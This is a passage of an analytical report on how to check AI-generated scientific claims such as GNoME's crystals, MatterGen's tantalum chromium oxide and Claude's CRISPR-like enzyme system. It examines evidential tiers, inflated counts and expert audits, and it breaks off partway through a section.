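# Checking scientific claims that machines generate faster than experts can verify them

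## What machine-generated candidates are and why checking has fallen behind

AI systems now propose crystals, drug molecules, protein structures, effects of gene variants and mathematical proofs, often in sets of thousands or millions. A candidate is a single proposal that nobody has yet confirmed, and a generator is the system that produces candidates. Most generators work with a filter, an automated step that discards or ranks candidates before experts review them or experiments test them. Verification comes after filtering and means establishing that a candidate is what the generator's output describes, by experiment, expert judgement or formal proof (a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step).

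Generators and filters run on computers, so their output grows with computing power. Verification depends mostly on laboratories and people. To find out whether a proposed crystal exists, a chemist has to find a recipe, heat the ingredients and identify what comes out, which can take months. Researchers had more ideas than they could test long before AI, but the ratio of ideas to tests has grown, as the published counts from one materials project show.

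### One crystal's path through GNoME

In November 2023 Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, announced GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system for finding new inorganic crystals. Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on such crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals and named a few, including Li₄MgGe₂S₇, a compound of lithium, magnesium, germanium and sulphur with possible optical uses.

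GNoME proposes crystals like this one in two ways. The structural pipeline modifies known crystals, so each proposal includes a position for every atom. The compositional pipeline starts from a chemical formula alone and searches more randomly.

A neural network then estimates the energy of each proposal. Graphcore's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, a summary from the chip company's research group, describes the two forms of this network. In the structural form, each atom is a node in a graph, and a link joins any two atoms closer than a set distance. In the compositional form, each element is a node weighted by its proportion in the formula, and all the nodes are linked to one another. Li₄MgGe₂S₇, for example, has four nodes. Both forms predict the total energy of the crystal, and proposals with unpromising energies are filtered out.

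The remaining candidates go on to density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate quantum calculation of a material's energy and structure. An exact calculation would have to track how every electron affects every other, which is infeasible for almost any real solid. DFT instead works with the density of electrons at each point in space and approximates the part of the energy for which physicists have no exact usable formula. Aykol (2024), a member of the GNoME team, calls this stage "confirmation" in a set of slides, but the confirmation is a second, better calculation, and no one has made the material yet.

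The developers fed the DFT results back into the network's training and repeated the cycle, a method called active learning. During the project, the discovery rate rose from under 10% to over 80%. This rate is a precision, the share of selected candidates that pass when checked with DFT. It measures how well the network predicts DFT results, not how often those results are right about a real powder.

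To pass, a crystal needs computed stability, and a low energy is not enough for that. The atoms must also have no way of lowering their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Li₄MgGe₂S₇ contains the same atoms as two units of lithium sulphide, one of magnesium sulphide and two of germanium disulphide, so one of the comparisons is

ΔE = E(Li₄MgGe₂S₇) − [2E(Li₂S) + E(MgS) + 2E(GeS₂)]

A crystal counts as stable only if no mixture of known compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy. If ΔE, the crystal's energy minus the energy of such a mixture, is positive, the crystal could release energy by breaking down into that mixture. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable compounds lie on the lower boundary, called the convex hull.

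Under that definition, whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing materials are known. All 2.2 million GNoME crystals fell below the hull drawn from earlier discoveries. When the developers redrew the hull to include the new crystals, only about 380,000 were still on it. Other crystals from the same project had displaced the rest, more than four-fifths of the original set. GNoME seems to have displaced some older entries too. Merchant and Cubuk put the number of stable crystals at 48,000 before GNoME and 421,000 after it, several thousand fewer than the sum of 48,000 and 380,000. A future search could displace some of the 380,000.

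Computed stability also doesn't determine whether a crystal can exist. Diamond fails the test because carbon has a lower energy in graphite, yet diamonds last. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the project's paper in *Nature*, reports that the main database of experimentally observed inorganic crystals holds about 200,000 entries, of which about 20,000 are computationally stable. Repeat entries, and crystals too disordered for a standard calculation, probably explain part of that difference. The more important problem here is that a crystal can be computationally stable and still have no workable recipe, since the usual calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and contains no information about how to make it.

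After DFT, the crystal is listed in a database. DeepMind committed to contributing the 380,000 crystals to the Materials Project, an open database of computed materials, and also published them itself. Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery*, the page that hosts the data, gives the more exact figure of 381,000 and mentions an expansion in August 2024.

Experiments come only after this. A chemist who has tried to make Li₄MgGe₂S₇ will usually examine the product by powder X-ray diffraction (XRD). The regularly spaced layers of atoms in the powder scatter a beam of X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. The chemist compares this pattern with the one expected from the proposed crystal. Judging the match takes skill, because the product is often a mixture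 whose peaks overlap, and because related crystals can have nearly identical patterns.

An outside team had made Li₄MgGe₂S₇ independently of GNoME, and GNoME's developers found the match when they searched the literature. They found 736 such matches in all.

| What the crystal has behind it | Number of crystals |
|---|---|
| DFT energy below the hull of earlier discoveries | 2.2 million |
| A place on the hull after the new crystals joined it | about 380,000 |
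| An outside team's report of having made it | 736 |

The last row is about 0.2% of the row above it, but hardly anyone had tried to make the other crystals, so that figure is not a success rate. Merchant and Cubuk read the last row more favourably, as a demonstration that the predictions "accurately reflect reality". The 736 crystals are evidence that the pipeline can find real ones. They can't be used to work out how often it goes wrong, because chemists seldom publish failed syntheses and a literature search therefore turns up mostly successes. Materials chemists later disputed how many of the listed crystals should count as new materials.

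### What runs short

Establishing that a listed compound is real requires a furnace and a diffractometer, someone who can interpret the result, and ideally a second group to make the compound again. Instrument time, specialist attention and independent repetition are all scarce, and having more of one does little to ease the shortage of the others.

Instrument time is the most visible shortage. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a policy paper that draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. Robots help with some experiments. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds in work published alongside GNoME, but outside experts later contested the claim. Even if the claim is right, 41 is a small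 number compared with 380,000. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that the experiments open to automation are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots also cannot shorten some delays, such as the time cell lines take to grow.

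Because mathematics needs no instruments, the shortage of specialist attention is easy to see there in isolation. A computer can check a formal proof without supervision, but mathematicians still have to understand the result and judge its value. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on a proof-writing system called Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them. In the experimental sciences, experts are needed earlier, to find the errors. Vivek Natarajan, who works on Co-Scientist, DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses, says in the same paper that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole output, and that spotting it can take a scientist with deep expertise. Journals draw reviewers from the same small pool of experts, and Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that finding willing reviewers for a paper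 now takes months.

Independent repetition requires a second group with its own instruments and specialists, and a reason to use them on another group's result. It is hard to arrange even when no laboratory is needed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but for only 38% (nine systems) had they released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small, though the two people who classified the systems agreed more on what had been released than on vaguer questions such as how autonomous a system was.

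### How large the gap is

GNoME is one project in one field. The most direct evidence for science more broadly is a survey of 637 active scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in fields from physics to the social sciences. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI in Science*, a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Forty-one percent of respondents said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese press summary, the backlog question asked for a comparison with three years earlier. The summary also reports that 24% of respondents named physical experiments and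 data collection as the main constraint on their work, rising to 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Some accounts have inflated the backlog result, including Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), which opens with "nearly half" and then gives the correct 41% under a chart.

These are scientists' impressions of their own work, recalled from memory, not counts of hypotheses. Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted heavy users of AI; 47% of the respondents used it every day. The researchers also did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that many seemed worth considering, but that is a guess. Their quality matters because a backlog of good ideas would be a reason to add laboratories, while better filters would help more if most of the ideas are poor.

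In the same survey, respondents who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average. Of these, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters, so most people still save much more time than they spend checking. Codreanu calls this checking time a "verification tax". It is highest in the health and life sciences, where checking an output can mean running the experiment.

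Usage logs provide similar evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. The logs don't record checks made outside the chat window, so a third could well be an underestimate. The more frequent follow-up on difficult requests suggests that the work falls to the people with the least time to spare.

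Why would faster ideas lead to a queue and not simply to faster science? Blekhman's answer is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task takes up a fraction *p* of a project and somebody makes that task *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Suppose that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project. Making them a hundred times faster gives a speedup of 1 / (0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05, so the project finishes roughly 5% sooner. The law describes a single project. Sina also gives a made-up example of a laboratory that takes in ideas continuously, which is closer to the backlog in the survey. The laboratory has ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it has a hundred ideas and can test ten. The number of tested ideas rises by a quarter, while the number left untested each month rises from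 two to ninety.

Leaving ninety of a hundred ideas untested does no harm if the ten that get tested are the right ones. *Conjecture Machines* describes how Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He picked two himself and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. A generator that ranks its candidates this well saves laboratory time. But five drugs, in a case that the developer chose to publicise, are weak evidence that Co-Scientist usually ranks candidates this well, and finding out would take the kind of checking that is already in short supply.

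Both the survey and *Conjecture Machines* come at least partly from a company that builds generators, and Liao and colleagues' study comes from another, OpenAI. DeepMind's term for the problem, "validation bottleneck", suits such a company because it implies that the ideas are good and the laboratories are slow. DeepMind also recommends public money both for access to AI agents and for the facilities to test what they propose. However, a developer gains little by conceding that its products have not sped up most experimental science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which comes from outside the industry, also describes experimental validation as still expensive and time-consuming, and adds that scientists are unlikely to test AI-generated hypotheses without good reason to expect a result. It seems safe to accept that checking has fallen behind, but how far is much less certain, since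 nobody has yet counted the backlog directly.

The shortage may already be affecting which questions scientists ask. Nearly half of the respondents in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, though most also reported broader research agendas. Sina's summary links the safer choices to problems with plentiful data and clear standards of success, where checking is also easiest.

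Someone who receives a large set of candidates has to restate the announcement as a claim that a test could refute, work out what resources each kind of check requires, audit a sample, and choose which of the remaining candidates to test. After these steps, the report covers automated checkers, journal publication and correction, how to pay the people who do the checking, and finally how to supervise AI systems whose work exceeds what experts can judge.

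## Turning an announcement into a claim that can be checked

Nobody can check the headline "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning" as it stands, because it isn't clear what result would prove it wrong. A checkable version needs an evidential tier, a reference set and a denominator. The evidential tier is the level of support the candidates have reached, from a calculation up to reproduction by an outside laboratory. The reference set is the collection of known materials the developers compared their candidates with, and it needs a date. The denominator is the total number of candidates or attempts behind the announced successes.

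With these details added, the GNoME headline becomes a set of statements, each of which a sceptic can test by repeating a calculation, searching a database or counting. DFT calculations place 381,000 crystals on the convex hull. The developers generated more than a billion candidate structures while searching for compositions missing from two databases as they stood in the first half of 2021. Outside teams have made 736 of the crystals.

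### Evidential tiers for materials

| Tier | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Almost nothing | Whether the structure makes chemical sense |
| Computed stable | Breakdown into known competing compounds, if the calculation is accurate | Unknown competitors, the effects of heat and disorder, and whether a recipe exists |
| Absent from named databases | A match with any entry, under the matching rule the developers chose | Known compounds with a different description, later entries, and work outside the databases |
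| Synthesised | The objection that nobody can make anything from the recipe | What the product is, since a powder may be a mixture or a known compound |
| Structure determined | Arrangements of atoms that fit the measurements clearly worse | Mistakes in the fit, and small differences in composition |
| Property measured | Reliance on a calculated value alone | Flaws in the sample, and whether the property is good enough for any use |
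| Independently reproduced | Faults peculiar to one laboratory | Errors that both laboratories share, and cost and manufacture at scale |

A candidate doesn't have to pass these tiers in order. Chemists can make a compound and measure its properties before finding that it was already in a database. Absence from databases is evidence of novelty, while most of the other tiers concern whether the material exists and what it does. A useful restatement therefore gives the number of candidates that have passed each tier. Without those numbers, a reader can easily assume that the evidence for the best candidate applies to the whole set. Proofs need different tiers, which a later section sets out.

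### "Discovered", "new" and "stable"

When an announcement says that a material has been "discovered", the claim usually rests on a calculation, but most readers assume that somebody has made the material. Jonathan Godwin, who left DeepMind in 2022 to found the materials company Orbital Materials, told Nature it was "pretty implausible" to call 2.2 million unsynthesised things new materials. Computational chemists had used the word this way for years before DeepMind did, calling a crystal discovered once they had calculated that it was stable. The word causes little confusion within the field, but it can mislead people who don't know the convention.

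The word "material" is itself disputed. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, want to reserve it for compounds with some demonstrated use. According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, they would call the GNoME entries "crystalline inorganic compounds". By their definition, a candidate becomes a material only around the "property measured" tier.

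"New" normally means absent from named databases on a particular date, but a reader will take it to mean that nobody knew of the material. For GNoME, the databases were the Materials Project as of March 2021 and the Open Quantum Materials Database as of June 2021. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* reports that other researchers added 3,182 compositions to the Materials Project after those dates, that GNoME had also found 2,202 of these, and that 91% of the shared ones matched in structure. The developers present this overlap as validation, and it is fair evidence that GNoME's calculations agree with other people's. It also means that about 2,000 of the "new" crystals were already in a public database when DeepMind announced them in November 2023. The definition can also change after publication, as it did when the team behind the A-Lab redefined "novel" for its own results.

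"Stable" here means computed stability, but readers tend to assume that a stable material will sit on a shelf without decomposing. Developers also use different cutoffs. GNoME's final count includes only crystals on the hull. For MatterGen, Microsoft's system for generating crystals to order, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) use a looser cutoff. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, they count a structure as stable if its energy is no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull. This allows for the many real materials that lie a little above the hull, but the choice of cutoff greatly changes the count. The researchers ran DFT on 1,024 MatterGen structures and compared the energies with two hulls, one from the Materials Project and one from a larger combined dataset.

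| Rule for "stable" | Materials Project hull | Larger combined hull |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull | 78% | 75% |
| Below the hull | 13% | 3% |

Either 78% or 3% of the same structures count as stable, depending on the threshold and the reference set. Both figures are correct, but a stability percentage is nearly meaningless unless the threshold and reference set are reported with it.

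The approximation used in the calculation also matters, though much less. GNoME's developers recalculated some of their crystals with a more accurate form of DFT. About 84% of those with two or three elements were still stable, as were 86.8% of those with four, so roughly one in six or seven failed. In the Materials Project, an established database, 90% were still stable, so GNoME's entries are only slightly less likely to stay stable under the better calculation.

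### The GNoME release, line by line

The title of the release applies "discovered" and "materials" to 2.2 million entries at the "computed stable" tier. Its subtitle narrows the claim to 380,000 stable materials "that could power future technologies", but no experiment could contradict a claim about what they "could" power. After the first few paragraphs, Merchant and Cubuk accurately refer to "predictions" and "promising candidates for experimental synthesis", so readers who get that far are much better informed than those who stop at the top.

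Merchant and Cubuk also write that GNoME has "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity", but it has multiplied the number of known crystals with low calculated energies. To show that a material is technologically viable, somebody has to make it, measure a useful property and find a practical way to manufacture it.

The best-known line compares the 2.2 million crystals with "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". The release doesn't include the working, but the number seems to come from its statement that computational projects had helped discover 28,000 materials over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year:

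2,200,000 / 2,800 ≈ 786 years

The two counts in this division follow different rules. The 28,000 is the difference between the 48,000 stable crystals known before GNoME and the 20,000 known from experiments, so it counts crystals on the hull. Most of the 2.2 million dropped off the hull once the developers had redrawn it. Dividing like by like gives

381,000 / 2,800 ≈ 136 years

The pace of earlier work was also rising. The count of stable crystals from outside GNoME grew from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023, about 6,000 a year, and at that rate GNoME's 381,000 would have taken a little over 60 years. The speedup is still impressive, but it is a speedup in calculation, measured against other people's calculations. The comparison includes no estimate of how long chemists would need to make any of the crystals.

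Merchant and Cubuk report 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene, up from about 1,000 before, and mention superconductors as a possible use. The 52,000 come from a geometric test of whether the atoms form separate layers, which is not evidence of superconductivity. They also report 528 "potential" lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study. These passed a series of computed filters, including one for stability against lithium metal, so "potential" is a fair description.

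The release gives a discovery rate of "over 80%", which applies to the structural pipeline. When GNoME worked from a chemical formula alone, the rate was 33%, which appears in the paper but not in the release. Both rates are percentages of the candidates selected for DFT, not of the billion or so structures generated in the structural pipeline.

In the paper, the developers call the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", a phrase that Cheetham told Nature was "a red rag to a bull". The claim is nearly right if "stable" means computed to be stable, since that count rose 8.8-fold, from 48,000 to 421,000. At the "synthesised" tier, the project produced no expansion of its own, because outside teams made all 736 matching materials.

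Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who has since left DeepMind to found the start-up Periodic Labs, defends such lists. He told Nature that GNoME's main purpose is to point researchers towards compounds worth investigating, and that nobody can simulate a material and expect a product to follow. He also said that many of the predicted structures will probably be less orderly than the calculations suggest. The GNoME paper partly supports him, because its conclusion lists "synthesizability" among the open problems. A DeepMind spokesperson added that GNoME structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds.

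This is a persuasive defence of the dataset but a much weaker defence of the title, because pointing to a possible material is different from discovering one. DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper, and in the same statement described the results as "candidate materials". There would have been much less to argue about if the title had included the word "candidate". Treating the results as signposts also implies a different test of success, which is how often chemists who follow one find the material it points to. That test requires a count of failed attempts, which is missing for both the 736 matches and the caesium compounds.

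### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

MatterGen's developers ran laboratory tests and reported how many candidates their results were drawn from. Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, *MatterGen*, describes a tool that "directly generates novel materials" to a user's requirements. To demonstrate it, the team requested crystals with four target values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists being squeezed from all sides. The targets ranged from 50 to 200 gigapascals (GPa), and the team generated 8,192 candidates for each.

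| Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Generated | 32,768 |
| Left after filters for novelty, computed stability and oxygen content | 75 |
| Chosen for synthesis after expert inspection | 4 |
| Made | 1 |

The one success was TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Zeni and colleagues report that its measured property was within 20% of the target, which is true of the figure they chose. They pressed a tiny probe into the sample to measure its stiffness in one direction (Young's modulus, *E*), then converted the result to a bulk modulus *K* with a standard formula:

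*K* = *E* / [3(1 − 2*ν*)]

Poisson's ratio, *ν*, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. The team took its value, 0.30, from a DFT calculation, so the measured bulk modulus is partly computed. If the true ratio were 0.25, the same reading would give a bulk modulus a fifth lower. Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, which is 21% below the target of 200. The team used the highest, 169 GPa, because gaps in the powder sample had probably lowered the readings. This reasoning is sensible, but the headline accuracy depends on it. Even that measurement is 24% below the 222 GPa that DFT had predicted for this crystal.

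The team had tested one property of one material. The Decoder, a trade publication, reported that the material's properties had matched the predictions "about 80 percent of the time", as though the team had tested many properties or many materials.

The larger problem was with the word "new". In a real crystal, two elements often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite element at every position, so databases often represent a disordered material by one or more ordered versions of it. A generator trained on such data can propose another ordered version, and a program that compares structures may fail to match it to the known material. MatterGen's developers knew about this problem, so they wrote a matching program to handle it and added 117,652 disordered structures to their reference set. They also stated that the compound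 they had made was a disordered version of the one MatterGen had proposed.

The reference set still contained a close relative of the compound. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (*Materials Horizons*), traced the compound to an oxide with equal parts tantalum and chromium. Chemists first reported that oxide in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972. The two structures look different because the teams described the repeating unit from different angles. Rotating one structure by a quarter turn puts the oxygen atoms in the same places, within measurement error. MatterGen's training data also contained three ordered versions of the 1971 compound.

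Juelsholt then reanalysed the team's X-ray data using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated diffraction pattern fits the measured one. The atoms in Zeni and colleagues' published model did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Vibration and composition both affect the heights of the peaks, so an error in one distorts the estimate of the other. With realistic vibrations, the model fitted the data better, and tantalum occupied about 43% of the metal positions, compared with the 33% MatterGen had proposed and the 50% in the known compound. Juelsholt had to guess at a correction for the instrument, whose details the original team had not described, and accepts that 43% may be wrong too. The value barely changed, however, when the refinement used other assumptions.

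MatterGen's claim to have found a new material seems to fail on any definition a buyer of materials would care about. Nobody had reported the exact one-third composition before, and Juelsholt acknowledges that chemists disagree about whether a new ratio in a known series counts as a new material. But tantalum and chromium mix in this structure over a wide, well-documented range, and anyone can name an unreported ratio inside it. A new ratio would be interesting if it performed better than nearby ones, but the known compound has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, which is closer to the target than that of the one-third composition.

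We can't infer much about MatterGen's overall error rate from this case, since it concerns a single compound. Among MatterGen's other public predictions, Juelsholt found no matches to previously reported compounds except some iron oxides that the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. Zeni and colleagues report better evidence for MatterGen elsewhere in their paper. Of the 32,768 candidates, 101 matched crystals that chemists had made but that were missing from the training data. The team calculated the bulk modulus for 95 of these, and on average it was within 23 GPa of the target. This result may have drawn less attention because it involves no new material.

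Juelsholt concludes that people must inspect every predicted compound. But experts had inspected the 75 finalists before choosing four, so inspection alone was not enough. Someone had to ask specifically whether the ordered crystal was really a known disordered one.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search that ran "with only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), a secondary account, reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and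 wrote reports on 20.

One of the systems, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the row stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target, so readers may hope that ART could become an editing tool too.

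Biology needs its own tiers, and the announcement combines several. The lowest is that the pattern exists in the DNA, which anyone with the sequences can confirm. The second is evidence that the virus uses it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The third is knowing what the system does, which nobody did as of early October. When Anthropic revised its page on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. The fourth would be a demonstration of gene editing, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results don't include one.

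Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes the find more narrowly, as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. That wording fits the evidence better than "enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats", which describes the layout accurately but also suggests a use.

The dispute over "novel" began within days. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the system. He told Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, that he had described it in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He does not allege that Anthropic took his work deliberately, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search depended on more prior knowledge and human guidance than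 "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, also cites his account that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment, according to Recul.

Mestre's work was unpublished, so no search of databases or journals would have found it. Anthropic's claim can be true if "novel" means absent from the published literature, but false if it means that nobody knew of the pattern. Only dated drafts and analyses from Copenhagen could show whether someone already knew, and outsiders haven't been able to compare them with Anthropic's evidence. If Mestre is right, the finding is somewhat less novel but more credible, because two groups found the same pattern.

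That Claude worked "autonomously" is a separate claim with its own evidence. Anthropic says its scientists supplied the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude notices the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the 21 hours, but they can't establish what Claude had already learned in training or how much biological judgement went into the prompt. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin observed that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He considers such systems good at "grunt work" under expert direction.

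Both sides could probably accept a plainer version. Prompted by Anthropic's scientists, Claude agents surveyed more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and picked out a repeat array and partner gene that apparently nobody had published. The repeats are active during infection, but their function is unknown. Readers would also want to know how the other reports among the 20 have done in laboratory tests.

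### Why announcements favour large counts

A company with computing power can easily produce a large count, and the count is hard to refute. Juelsholt needed one careful paper to undermine a claim about one compound, but disproving one of GNoME's 381,000 crystals would barely change the total. Counts are also easier to report than tiers, since a journalist can repeat "2.2 million" without explaining a convex hull.

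Research on health news suggests that news stories often repeat exaggerations in press releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. When a release drew exaggerated conclusions about people from an animal study, 86% of the related stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. One explanation is that reporters are short of time. According to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, journalists routinely reuse material from releases without enough independent checking, and the releases seldom include caveats.

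Exaggerated press releases did not appear to attract more news coverage in earlier research, according to *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019). Press offices also seem able to exaggerate less. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after research on the problem was published, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the research caused the drop. All these studies concern health-related research, and none measured inflated counts. Applying their findings to AI companies is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the route from release to news story is the same.

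A famous name does not guarantee an accurate announcement, as every release in Sumner and colleagues' sample came from a leading university. It can also make expert reviewers less critical. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computing conference where only some reviewers could see who had written each paper. Seeing the names made reviewers more favourable to papers from famous authors and top universities, and roughly doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for papers from top companies. The large sets of candidates now come mostly from such companies.

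Failures are the easiest thing to leave out of an announcement, even a careful one. In mid-2026 OpenAI published solutions, with formal proofs, to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that the company had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. That number doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it does affect the cost per solution. If OpenAI tried a hundred problems to solve these ten, each solution cost up to $20,000 rather than up to $2,000.

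### Questions to ask about any announcement

- Which tiers have the candidates passed, and how many have passed each one?
- What threshold and what method lie behind "stable", "active" or "successful"?
- Which databases and publications did the developers search before calling the results new, on what date, and what counted as a match?
- How many candidates did they generate, how many did they select, and who made the selection?
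- How many did they try to make, test or prove, and how many of those attempts failed?
- Is the reported measurement an average or the best of several, and does any part of it come from a calculation?
- Do both sides of any comparison, such as "800 years", follow the same counting rule?
- What did people contribute before, during and after the automated search?
- Has anyone outside the project repeated the result or re-examined the raw data?

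## How experts checked the GNoME and A-Lab claims

By April 2024, two groups of chemists had published audits of the claims from the previous November. One group checked part of GNoME's list of crystals, and the other re-examined the powders that the A-Lab, the automated laboratory at Berkeley, had reported as new compounds. Both relied on databases of known crystals, data the developers had published, and long experience of which elements behave alike in solids. They did not make any of the compounds themselves.

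The GNoME and A-Lab disputes are separate, though press reports often treat them as one. The A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project and only cross-checked them against DeepMind's data, so its success or failure is weak evidence about GNoME's 381,000 crystals.

### Cheetham and Seshadri's review of GNoME

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, proposed three tests for a predicted material. It should be credible, meaning chemists could make the proposed composition with the proposed structure. It should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of a known compound. It should also show some evidence of utility. They examined three portions of the data, choosing each in a different way.

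| What they examined | How they chose it | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an archive within the Materials Project | The first 250 | Obvious signs that an entry lacked novelty |
| 10 of the 384,870 entries in the full database, as it stood in January 2024 | At random | A known crystal with the same structure |
| All 384,870 entries | No selection | Unusual symmetry and scarce radioactive elements |

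Only the ten entries were a random sample of GNoME's structures, though 404 Media described the whole review as based on one. The mistake is understandable, because Cheetham and Seshadri's introduction mentions a "small, randomized subset" of both collections. Later in the paper they explain that they read the first 250 entries and that this part of their scrutiny was "selective". A selective search can show that a problem exists, but estimating how common it is requires a random sample. Ten entries can support only a very rough estimate, as a later section shows.

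The most common fault they found in the first 250 entries was an improbable ordering of metal ions. TbSmSeO₂, for example, contains terbium and samarium, two rare-earth metals whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. In GNoME's version, each metal occupies its own set of positions. In a real crystal, the two would almost certainly share positions at random, making the compound a close relative of La₂SeO₂, whose structure was published in 1960.

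DFT tends to produce this error because of the temperature it describes. Whether atoms order themselves depends on the free energy of the crystal:

*F* = *E* − *TS*

*E* is the energy, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *S* is the entropy, which rises with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. When two elements share positions at random in equal numbers, mixing adds an entropy of *k* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C, a common furnace temperature, this lowers the free energy by

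*kT* ln 2 ≈ 0.076 electronvolts per shared position

The ordered crystal forms at that temperature only if ordering lowers the energy by more than this. The usual DFT calculation describes absolute zero, where the *TS* term vanishes, so even a tiny reduction in energy makes the ordered version look stable. For two ions as similar as terbium and samarium, whose radii differ by about 4%, the reduction is probably far too small for the ordered crystal to form in a furnace.

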